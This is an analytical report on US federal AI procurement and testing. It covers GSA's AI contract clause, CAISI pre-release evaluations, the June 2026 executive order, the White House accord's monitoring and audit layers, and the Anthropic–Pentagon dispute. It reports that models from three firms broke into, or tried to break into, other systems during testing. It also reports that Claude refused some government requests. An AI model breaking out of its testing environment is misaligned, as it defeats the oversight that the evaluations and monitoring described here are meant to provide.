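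Contractors thought the draft was better but wanted further changes, Robles (2026) reported in *GSA's draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms*. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) warned that the draft clause could discourage companies from selling to the government, because many of the duties assumed that the contractor owned the model. The Professional Services Council, another contractors' group, called it unworkable to pass the duties on to the developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download (PSC, 2026). In *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026), ACT, a trade group for technology companies, asked GSA to exempt open-weight developers that host nothing for the government. That is a strong point, since a company that has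 only posted a model online may not know that a contractor is using it. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also objected to the treatment of open-source AI and to the "unbiased AI principles", according to Will (2026) in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the clause.

GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer and issued the final text at the end of September.

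| | March draft | June draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products covered | All AI sold through the schedule | Language models that process government data, except those embedded in common products | Language models that the government buys, including document and productivity tools |
| Duties down the supply chain | Prime contractor answers for its providers | Duties depend on role, such as developer or operator | Subcontractors have duties if they handle government data |
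| "Unbiased AI principles" | Listed in full | Still included | List removed, but contractors must supply related documents on request |
| Suspension of use | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Supplier's liability for removal costs after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, for breaching the principles | Capped | At most 25 percent of the affected order |

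Under the last of these terms, a supplier that loses a $10 million order for cause could owe up to $2.5 million for removing its system. The final version also replaces the list of principles with a milder requirement that contractors use reasonable efforts to make a model prioritize accuracy and objectivity when users ask for facts.

The government's right to run its own tests stayed almost word for word the same through both revisions, and none of the objections above was aimed at it. The March draft and the final clause both let the government assess a model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and other factors of its choosing. Will reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, accepted testing for bias but found the phrase about ideological content unclear.

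### What an agency can do under the final clause

Zava explains from the clause's text that the government can run its own automated benchmarks on the system as deployed and configured for its users. This is better than testing the underlying model alone, because a product's search tools, instructions and settings also affect its answers. GSA's March draft would have required contractors to provide the tools for such tests, but the final version requires only their best efforts. The draft also treated the test questions and methods as government data that the government did not have to disclose, so suppliers could not have prepared for them.

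An agency might never use this right, since the clause does not oblige it to test anything. The right covers only automated assessments, which leaves out some of the most informative tests. A hospital that wants clinicians to compare draft notes with recordings of appointments would be wise to put that in its order. Because the right applies to a system already in use, a test can affect the choice of supplier only when the agency renews an order or moves work to a competitor.

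The seven-day notice covers material changes that make a model less truthful, worsen its performance, increase bias or weaken its safeguards. Contractors must describe the change, its purpose, how they evaluated it and any harm they found. The seven days start when the contractor identifies the change. If a developer updates a model on 1 March and the contractor notices worse answers on 20 March, the agency may not hear until 27 March, after its staff have used the weaker model for nearly four weeks. GSA's March draft required 30 days' notice before a contractor added a new AI provider, and Alston & Bird describe both 30-day and seven-day notices in the June draft.

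The notice rule also gives contractors a reason not to retest their products. A contractor that retests after every update will find more problems and have to report them, so it may look less reliable than one that never retests. The natural remedy is for the agency to run its own benchmarks, which can expose problems that a careless contractor missed.

Before a contractor replaces or withdraws a model, it must use reasonable efforts to give the agency access to the old and new versions at the same time. The agency gets at least 30 calendar days to evaluate a major version and 15 for a minor one. If a reviewer needs 15 minutes to check one output, 300 outputs take 75 hours, or a little over nine working days, which just fits into 15 calendar days. Checking 300 outputs from each version takes 150 hours, which one reviewer could finish in 30 calendar days but not in 15. The distinction between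 major and minor versions therefore matters, but GSA defined neither term in its March draft, and developers choose their own version numbers.

Zava suggests comparing the models on acceptable answers, failed tasks, speed and cost per completed task. An agency needs its test cases ready before the window opens, or it will spend most of that time writing them.

Contractors that do not control the model have lighter duties. If another company decides to withdraw it, the contractor must tell its customer within five business days and make best efforts to arrange access to the successor when it becomes available. Zava gives the example of a Claude model. On 30 September, Anthropic announced that it would retire the model on 30 November 2026. A contractor that waited the full five business days would have told its customer on 7 October, leaving 54 days. That is enough for a 30-day evaluation if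 the new model is available. If the developer had given only three weeks' notice, the contractor could not have provided 30 days of access to both models.

For systems that act in several steps, the contractor must supply a summary of the steps the system recorded, including which models it used and where it found its information. This should help an agency work out why a test failed, though GSA acknowledges that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". If a system lacks this feature when the contract is awarded, the contractor can provide a temporary substitute while developing it.

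An agency can suspend use of a model at any time, so it can stop using one that has begun inventing facts without first proving a breach of contract. The June draft linked suspension to performance problems, but GSA dropped that link, so a supplier with excellent results has no more protection against suspension than one with poor results. I expect some suppliers to charge more because of that uncertainty.

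The clause treats open models differently depending on how much their developers publish. Developers of fully open models publish the architecture, parameters, code and training data, while developers of open-weight models publish the parameters but not the training code and data. Will reports that contractors need not pass the clause's rules on foreign control down to suppliers of fully open models or other open-source components. This exception does not cover open-weight models. Many of the best-known open models, including Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families, are open-weight, so the exception applies to fairly few of the models that agencies are likely to want.

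The distinction makes some sense, because outsiders can look for hidden problems more easily when they can inspect the training data. But an open-weight model is not hard to test even without that data, because anyone can download it and run thousands of questions through it before a solicitation appears. The downloaded version also stays the same until someone replaces it, so the agency avoids the unannounced updates that make the seven-day notice necessary.

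### What agencies have done so far

The clause is a class deviation, so GSA can use it before completing a formal rulemaking. It applies to new solicitations and contracts from 19 October 2026. According to GSA (2026), contracting officers may apply such changes earlier and may choose whether to apply them to open solicitations and existing contracts. Many agencies may therefore keep buying AI on older terms for some time.

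*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* reports that GSA intended to add the clause to the Federal Supply Schedule in Refresh 34, scheduled for 6 November. It is unconfirmed whether the update included the clause. Zava's post of 27 November describes the clause as in effect since October but does not mention the Schedule. GSA had already postponed the clause from one refresh to the next in the spring, so the plan alone is weak evidence that GSA added it on time.

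There is little public evidence that agencies follow the testing rules. GAO's study of AI purchases is the most useful source, but some of its clearest examples of poor testing, such as the early work on the Defense Department's Maven program, predate the memos. GSA's reliability tests for USAi, which come before any multi-year awards, are closer to what OMB wanted.

VA's scribe purchase is a partial check on M-25-22, because the department issued its solicitation in March 2026, after the memo had taken effect. VA had already run pilots in its own clinics, which fits the memo's advice to test in realistic conditions. But the published figures from Abridge's pilot don't include an error rate for the notes, though VA may well have measured errors without publishing them.

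OMB's rules make it hard to check whether agencies comply. The required actions listed in M-25-22 do not include publishing test results. GSA was to build a shared library of contract language and other purchasing materials, but only for the executive branch. Each agency publishes its own summaries of waivers under M-25-21, but these would not show whether the agency had wrongly classified a use as low-impact. An auditor would learn more by sampling solicitations and asking for the test plan, the results and the points each bidder received.

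### Rules in Europe and California

The European Union relies on product law as well as on the buyer. Its AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to show that the systems meet a set of standards, whether the customer is public or private. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. The European Parliament and member states then backed a date of 2 December 2027 for uses such as decisions on public benefits. Until the duties apply, a public buyer that wants this protection has to write it into the contract. It can use the EU's voluntary model contract clauses for AI, which a group of public buyers updated in March 2025. The version for high-risk systems requires the supplier to test the system before delivery and, if the public body asks, to test it in that body's own environment.

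Britain's *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020) are also advisory. They recommend that buyers describe the problem they want to solve, avoid systems that nobody can explain, and plan for testing throughout a product's life. Buyers can give test results a large share of the marks when scoring bids, but the guidelines do not require this.

California puts more emphasis on disclosure. Under 2024 guidelines, bidders offering generative AI to state agencies fill in a fact sheet about it, and officials assess the risks before buying. This helps officials notice AI in products they might have taken for ordinary software. But a careless supplier can complete a fact sheet about as easily as a careful one, so the sheet does less to distinguish between them than the EU's tests before delivery.

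### Which suppliers each rule favors

OMB's requirement that agencies test the products they are offered helps suppliers whose products work well in a short trial on an agency's own network. That could include a small company with a better product than a famous rival's. But small companies are less able to lend engineers to several agencies for unpaid trials, so a long or elaborate test would favor large ones. When an agency decides that testing is impracticable, suppliers with the lowest prices or boldest claims have the advantage.

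The exemption for common commercial products favors companies whose office software agencies already use. Such a company can add a writing assistant to its word processor and stay outside M-25-22, while a start-up selling a similar assistant as a separate product must go through the tests. GSA's final clause reduces this advantage on the contracts it covers, because it includes document and productivity tools when the language model is a material feature. This seems the better approach, since an invented fact does as much damage in a familiar word processor as in a separate product.

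For high-impact uses, M-25-21 favors suppliers that already have evidence from similar settings and can help an agency complete its assessment. If the agency grants a waiver after the award, suppliers that saved money by not preparing benefit instead. National security systems are exempt from OMB's rules, so well-tested products lose their advantage there too, unless a military program writes its own test into the solicitation.

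M-26-04 suits large developers because they already publish model cards and usage policies, while a small firm that builds on someone else's model has to get these documents from that model's developer. OMB's preference for American-made AI helps US developers regardless of their test results. GSA's rules on foreign control work especially against Chinese open-weight models, even though an agency could test those models as freely as any others.

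GSA's clause favors developers that sell directly to the government, since they know when a model will change and can arrange access to the next one. Resellers depend on their suppliers for both. GSA's allowances for third-party models protect resellers from blame, but may also give agencies that buy from resellers less time to test. A contractor that runs an open-weight model on its own servers decides when the model changes and could make that a selling point.

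All these rules concern tests that the buyer demands, so they offer little to a supplier that insists on testing the buyer has not asked for. Because GSA's clause overrides conflicting terms of service, such a supplier would do best to negotiate its testing period into the order before signing, though the agency may then choose a competitor that can start sooner.

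## Early access for government evaluators

OMB's rules and GSA's clause concern products that an agency is buying or already uses. Government evaluators can also test a model before it goes on sale, under agreements separate from any purchase. One set of results could inform every agency. But none of the public documents about these agreements makes early access or a good result a condition of winning federal work.

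### What CAISI receives and tests

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The agreements gave it access to the companies' major new models "prior to and following their public release", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On 5 May 2026 the center signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, says the government had also renegotiated the earlier partnerships to match the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models. NIST did not break the figure down by company or say how many evaluations took place before a model's release.

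Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. Suppose a model can complete half of a set of hacking tasks, but its safeguards make it refuse 98 percent of such requests. Testers with only the public version would see it succeed about 1 percent of the time. With the safeguards off, they would see it succeed 50 percent of the time, which is closer to what a criminal could do after stealing the model or finding a way around its refusals.

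CAISI looks for risks to national security, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Its agreements allow testing in classified environments, where evaluators can use secret information they could not share with a company's ordinary staff. Specialists from other agencies may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes. The developer can use what it learns to improve the model, but has no stated duty to do so. NIST did not say how long a typical test takes.

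The public sees much less. The Congressional Research Service points out that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing. CAISI has still published some findings, including that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell short on accuracy, security and cost efficiency, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. A contracting officer could use such a comparison when choosing a supplier. But Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* recounts a later Wall Street Journal report, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out a new executive order.

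### The June order and the August framework

President Trump signed that order on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework. A developer can first ask the government whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides after consulting other officials, with the help of a classified benchmark of the model's cyber capabilities.

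If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order counts back from the release to partners, although news reports often describe the window as coming before public release. If a developer planned to give its partners a model on 1 October, the government's access could begin on 1 September, and the public might have to wait until well after October. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer a week and still follow the order's text.

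The order's test covers only cyber capabilities, so it is narrower than CAISI's work. A model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens could fall outside it. The order also gives the main jobs to the NSA, the Treasury and the government's cyber-defense agency, while NIST is only consulted. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that CAISI should lead the evaluations instead.

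Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline and went through it with company staff on 4 August. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among those present, along with some smaller companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites a later Semafor report that smaller and open-source developers had generally been left out of the discussions.

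*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who said the framework would not apply to open-weight models. If they are right, a company that submits a closed model for review may accept a delay of up to a month that a cheaper open-weight rival avoids. A bidder faces the same disadvantage when it alone insists on testing. The disadvantage may be small for now, since open models did not yet match the most advanced American ones, according to the article.

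As far as outsiders can confirm, the White House has not published the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish it and would give details only to participating companies. In September more than 25 organizations asked the White House to reconsider. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that the public did not know, among other things, which models it covers or who is allowed to read it.

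Britain's AI Security Institute also gets early access through voluntary agreements with developers. In late 2024 it worked with its US counterpart to test an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and the two institutes published their findings. That access was much like CAISI's, but the June order may make it harder to keep. Axios could not establish whether foreign governments would qualify as trusted partners, and Conner says the framework might prevent developers from sharing models with them. If British evaluators have to wait for the American review to end, they could start up to 30 days later, or receive a model too late to influence its release. Early access also has no obvious link to contracts in Britain, whose AI procurement guidelines are three years older than the institute.

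### Whether this amounts to licensing

The order expressly rules out using its section on frontier models to create a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that companies still need the government's permission. He bases this on what happened in the five weeks after the order.

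On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to both. Forlini reports that the government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before they became available again. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had planned to open the model to everyone but limited the release at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light", and OpenAI launched the model more widely the next day, 13 days after the preview.

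Conner infers that OpenAI agreed because it had just watched the government pull a competitor's models off the market. If so, a request worked as well as a legal order would have. Officials in effect set the standard for release, helped decide who could use the model early, and chose the date. But Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and he wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict dangerous models, with public disclosure and court review.

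The answer to Conner is that the order itself blocks nothing. A developer can release a model on schedule without asking whether it is covered, and break no rule in the order. The Commerce Department stopped Anthropic under export law, and would keep that power if the president revoked the order. A licensing system also normally requires permission for every product of a given kind. Google gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model in July, and Forlini mentions no delay or approval. The Congressional Research Service has the opposite concern, that major developers may decline to take part, or that reviews may be too short or cover too few models.

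Conner describes OpenAI's position that June more accurately, since a voluntary request is hard to refuse when the government has just used force on a rival. But this evidence doesn't show that the whole system amounts to "licensing". His case would be much stronger if a developer had declined the review, released a covered model anyway and suffered for it, but he describes no such refusal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* also suggests that officials acted against Anthropic more out of anger over its dispute with the Pentagon than out of fear of the model. If so, a developer on good terms with the administration would have less to fear from skipping a review.

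### The White House accord and its auditors

The next arrangement depends on auditors the companies hire. On 29 September 2026 the president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI, did not sign. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but do not appear in NIST's announcement.

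*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls independently, and an independent committee of the board receives reports from all three. The signatories must also prevent their models from breaking into other computer systems in unintended ways, which models from three of them had recently done or tried to do during testing.

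The accord set no dates, so the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some in December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a first board committee meeting on compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

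The order of these dates limits what an early audit could find. An auditor who starts on 31 December may have to wait a month for the standards needed to judge the company. Each company also sets its own standards. The signatories have promised to work on common ones, but until they agree, two companies could both pass while meeting quite different requirements, and a buyer would learn little from comparing their audits. Auditors may also not be frank about companies that pay them, a problem on which other industries have useful evidence.

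The accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that, at the launch, his vice president also favored working with AI companies over regulating them. A company that missed the January date would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure, but no penalty under the accord.

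### Whether early access affects contracts

The government considered a formal link between testing and purchasing. In May 2026, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported on a plan to require the Pentagon to safety-test AI models that federal, state and local governments use. Such a rule could have worked as an eligibility requirement, because a developer that refused the test would have had trouble selling to any public body. The June order does not include this requirement.

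The nearest thing in the order is an instruction to help agencies, states and operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. This could bring customers to developers whose models the NSA has designated. But the designation means that a model is unusually good at hacking, and a model can receive it without being safe or reliable. A presidential national security memorandum of 5 June calls for the most advanced models to be widely available to national security staff and for the systems they adopt to be reliable and controllable. As the Congressional Research Service describes it, the memorandum does not link either aim to early access.

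NIST's announcement of the CAISI agreements does not mention contracts. An agency could presumably ask bidders for a CAISI evaluation when it tests offers under OMB's memos, but the memos' main testing duties do not depend on one. An individual solicitation may already ask for an evaluation, or the unpublished framework may include a promise about contracts, but the documents the government has released would not show either.

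In past deals, too, an agreement with the evaluators was neither necessary for getting federal business nor enough to keep it. GSA's government-wide agreement with Google came nine months before NIST announced CAISI's agreement with Google DeepMind. Anthropic had a testing agreement from 2024, but the government still ordered agencies to stop using its technology. Both events came before the June order, however, and the government's practices may have changed since.

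The evidence of informal pressure is better, but it concerns a model's release and bears only indirectly on contracts. A developer that delays a release by two weeks at the government's request may also lose a sale. If VA's 17-day bidding window for medical scribes had coincided with the preview of GPT-5.6, a company planning to build its bid on that model would have waited 13 of those days for general access. The government's role in choosing trusted partners adds an incentive to participate. The newsletter essay *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* argues that this role makes participation a competitive asset, and that because the benchmark is secret, developers can find out whether a model is covered only by engaging with the government. A software contractor on the list of partners could start building on a new model weeks before its competitors. That would help both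 the contractor and the developer in later bids, even if no agency had scored a test.

Unpredictable delays may also help foreign suppliers. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, each sudden pause in access to American models risks pushing companies and governments toward Chinese ones, which are cheaper and nearly as capable. US agencies are unlikely to switch because their purchasing rules favor American AI, but other governments have fewer reasons to wait for American models.

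Other claims about contracts are conjecture. Officials might quietly favor companies that submit their models early, or penalize bidders that refuse, but no award in the public record was decided on either basis. Conner imagines a president who approves one company's model and holds back a competitor's because he has invested in the first. He presents this as something the secrecy would permit, not something that has happened.

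A government that wanted to reward good results in CAISI's tests would have trouble doing so at present. CAISI's findings go to developers and national security specialists, and NIST describes no way for a contracting officer at the VA to receive them. The officer would also need to know whether CAISI had tested the version on offer, with the safeguards that customers get. An agency could ask each bidder for a CAISI evaluation of the underlying model to cover dangers the agency cannot test for itself, though it would still need its own acceptance test. Developers without a CAISI agreement would then need a fair way to get one, or the requirement would mostly protect the companies that already have one.

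## Use restrictions and exclusion from contracts

In February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using models from Anthropic, which had agreed in 2024 to let government evaluators test its models before release. The order followed a dispute in which Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon would not accept a supplier that set such limits. Neither side had refused a test that the other demanded, but testing came into the dispute because Anthropic defended its limits partly by citing what it knew about Claude's failures.

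### The contract and the two limits

American intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin sets out the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), her ruling in one of the two lawsuits that followed. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency cleared Anthropic for top secret work after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, lists intelligence analysis and simulation among the military's uses of Claude. (The Department of War is the administration's name for the Defense Department.)

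Anthropic let the Pentagon do more with Claude than it allowed ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations. But its terms always barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what military users typed and had no technical means of stopping uses that broke the terms.

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses", which would leave the law as the only limit. For example, if an analyst may lawfully read any of a million public records about Americans, a model could read all of them and assemble a profile of each person, and the supplier would have no say unless a law forbade it. Anthropic raised this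 kind of objection, arguing that AI allows surveillance of Americans that "existing law was not written to address". It gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services. GSA included similar wording in the March draft of its own AI clause and later withdrew it.

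Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft terms from December to early March. On 24 February Amodei met Hegseth, who praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers security, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

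Amodei refused on 26 February. Anthropic said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026) that the Pentagon's latest wording had "made virtually no progress" on preventing the two uses. According to DW, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the military had no interest in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement or in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. If both men were sincere, they disagreed mainly about whether a supplier could hold the military to those limits by contract. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations.

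Trump posted his order at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase out Claude. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. The same day, GSA suspended Claude on USAi, the platform where GSA tests models for reliability, though no test result could have helped Anthropic after the order.

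The formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning, Michael sent Amodei a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon's chief information officer then told staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Lin dates that instruction to 5 March and the appeals court dated it to 6 March, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

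### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two separate laws, so the company filed two lawsuits on 9 March.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense legislation that Congress took up in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk it covers | An adversary may sabotage, maliciously add functions to "or otherwise subvert" a national security system | A supplier may sabotage, maliciously add functions to, extract data from "or otherwise manipulate" a product |
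| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Result | Anthropic won on 27 August 2026 | The Pentagon won, 2–1, on 25 September 2026 |

Congress wrote the older law to keep counterfeit parts and malicious code out of military systems. Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure would be enough, and explain this to Congress. Lin ruled that Hegseth had not met these conditions. His letters to Congress did not discuss alternatives. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, although Pentagon regulations assign that job to the undersecretary for intelligence. Lin also read the definition of a supply-chain risk as covering covert acts, but Anthropic had stated its terms openly.

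She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticizing it, which violated the First Amendment, and had given the company no fair chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that no statute let Hegseth forbid military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Anthropic lost on one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

Lin accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendor. Her ruling therefore protects a supplier from punishment but does not entitle it to a sale. The Pentagon could have let the contract lapse and bought from a competitor, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the switch.

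The appeals court, which was considering the designation under the newer law, had refused in April to suspend it while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference with military AI purchases during a conflict.

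Reason's *Anthropic's First Amendment Claim Against Department of War Rejected* (2026) quotes the September opinions at length. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. He reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, that those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and that a dispute over an overseas military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. On free speech, Katsas held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term rather than for its views on regulating AI. He also found that the company had received prompt notice and a fair opportunity to contest the decision.

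Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the word "manipulate". The majority took it to mean controlling or operating something, whatever the motive, and Henderson pointed out that in this sense a person manipulates a doorknob by turning it. Anthropic took it to mean deliberate subversion by deceptive means. Henderson thought the rest of the definition clearly favored Anthropic's narrower meaning. Her reading seems more natural, because "or otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage. The majority's reading also makes it hard to say which suppliers are safe from exclusion, since every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the law's legislative history also weighs against the majority's reading.

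The courts split partly because the two statutes are worded differently and partly because the judges disagreed about why the government acted. Lin thought the government's explanation was a pretext, partly because Michael prepared the supporting memo one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. Katsas accepted that the government acted because of the contract term.

Together, the rulings bar Anthropic from Pentagon work but not from work for the rest of the government. The supply chain risk label that the appeals court upheld bars the military and its contractors from using Claude, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. Lin blocked both Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's wider order to contractors.

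On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argued that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, was among the request's supporters. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably grant it. He noted that the court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

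### What Anthropic said about reliability

Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic considered both uses unsafe, based on its training and testing of Claude. In an email on 15 January, he wrote that the proposed limits reflected the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that the company was not second-guessing how the military runs its operations. In a public statement in February, he described some uses as "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company still held this view of autonomous weapons in September.

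Anthropic's limit on weapons rested partly on a factual claim that the two sides could have tested. They might have agreed on a set of simulated engagements, a maximum rate of wrongly chosen targets, and a promise to lift the limit if Claude stayed within that rate. The test would have been demanding, because testers would need about 30,000 decisions without a mistake to be 95 percent confident that Claude picks a wrong target less than once in 10,000 decisions. The simulations would also have to resemble real combat, including an enemy who is trying to fool the system.

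The surveillance limit is much harder to turn into a test. Anthropic also raised a reliability problem with surveillance, warning that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But its main objection was that such surveillance threatens people's rights, and a more reliable model would only make the surveillance more effective.

Lin's account of the negotiations includes no proposal to lift either limit after a successful test, and it leaves unclear whether the two sides discussed joint research on reliability. The closest thing to a flexible arrangement was an offer that Michael said Anthropic's leaders made in December, to consider exceptions if the Pentagon called them in real time. A commander would probably have found this the worst form of the offer, because the company would be making its decision in the middle of an operation, which a test completed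 beforehand would have avoided.

Also, a good test result probably would not have ended the dispute. Anthropic said that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", which sounds like a commitment that evidence alone would not change. The Pentagon objected to a supplier having any say over lawful operations, and a test of whether Claude was good enough could not have settled who decides.

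Claude models had passed the Pentagon's acceptance tests, but this did not protect Anthropic once it refused a contract term. Before each new model entered operational use, the department and outside cloud companies checked its security and gave it prompts that imitated real tasks. They compared its answers with those of other models and of people. Anthropic neither ran nor supervised these evaluations. Apart from the argument over restrictions, government customers had given Anthropic only positive feedback about Claude's performance.

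### Whether a supplier can alter its model

The government's case began with a four-page memo that Michael wrote on 2 March. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it thought the military had crossed one of its lines, and that the Pentagon would be depending on a black box controlled by a hostile company. If this risk were real, it would be serious, because a unit that plans around a tool and loses it mid-mission may be worse off than one that never had it.

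Michael also cited two incidents. In 2025, Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). And during a military operation, an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a comment to one of the Pentagon's software vendors. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that at the appeals hearing in May, Katsas and Rao suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's loss of trust in the vendor might be enough to justify the designation.

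The evidence contradicted the claim about sudden interference. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, change or shut down a model running on military systems. A deployed copy stays the same until the Pentagon decides to have it replaced. The incidents were also weaker evidence than they first appeared. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve the problem. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

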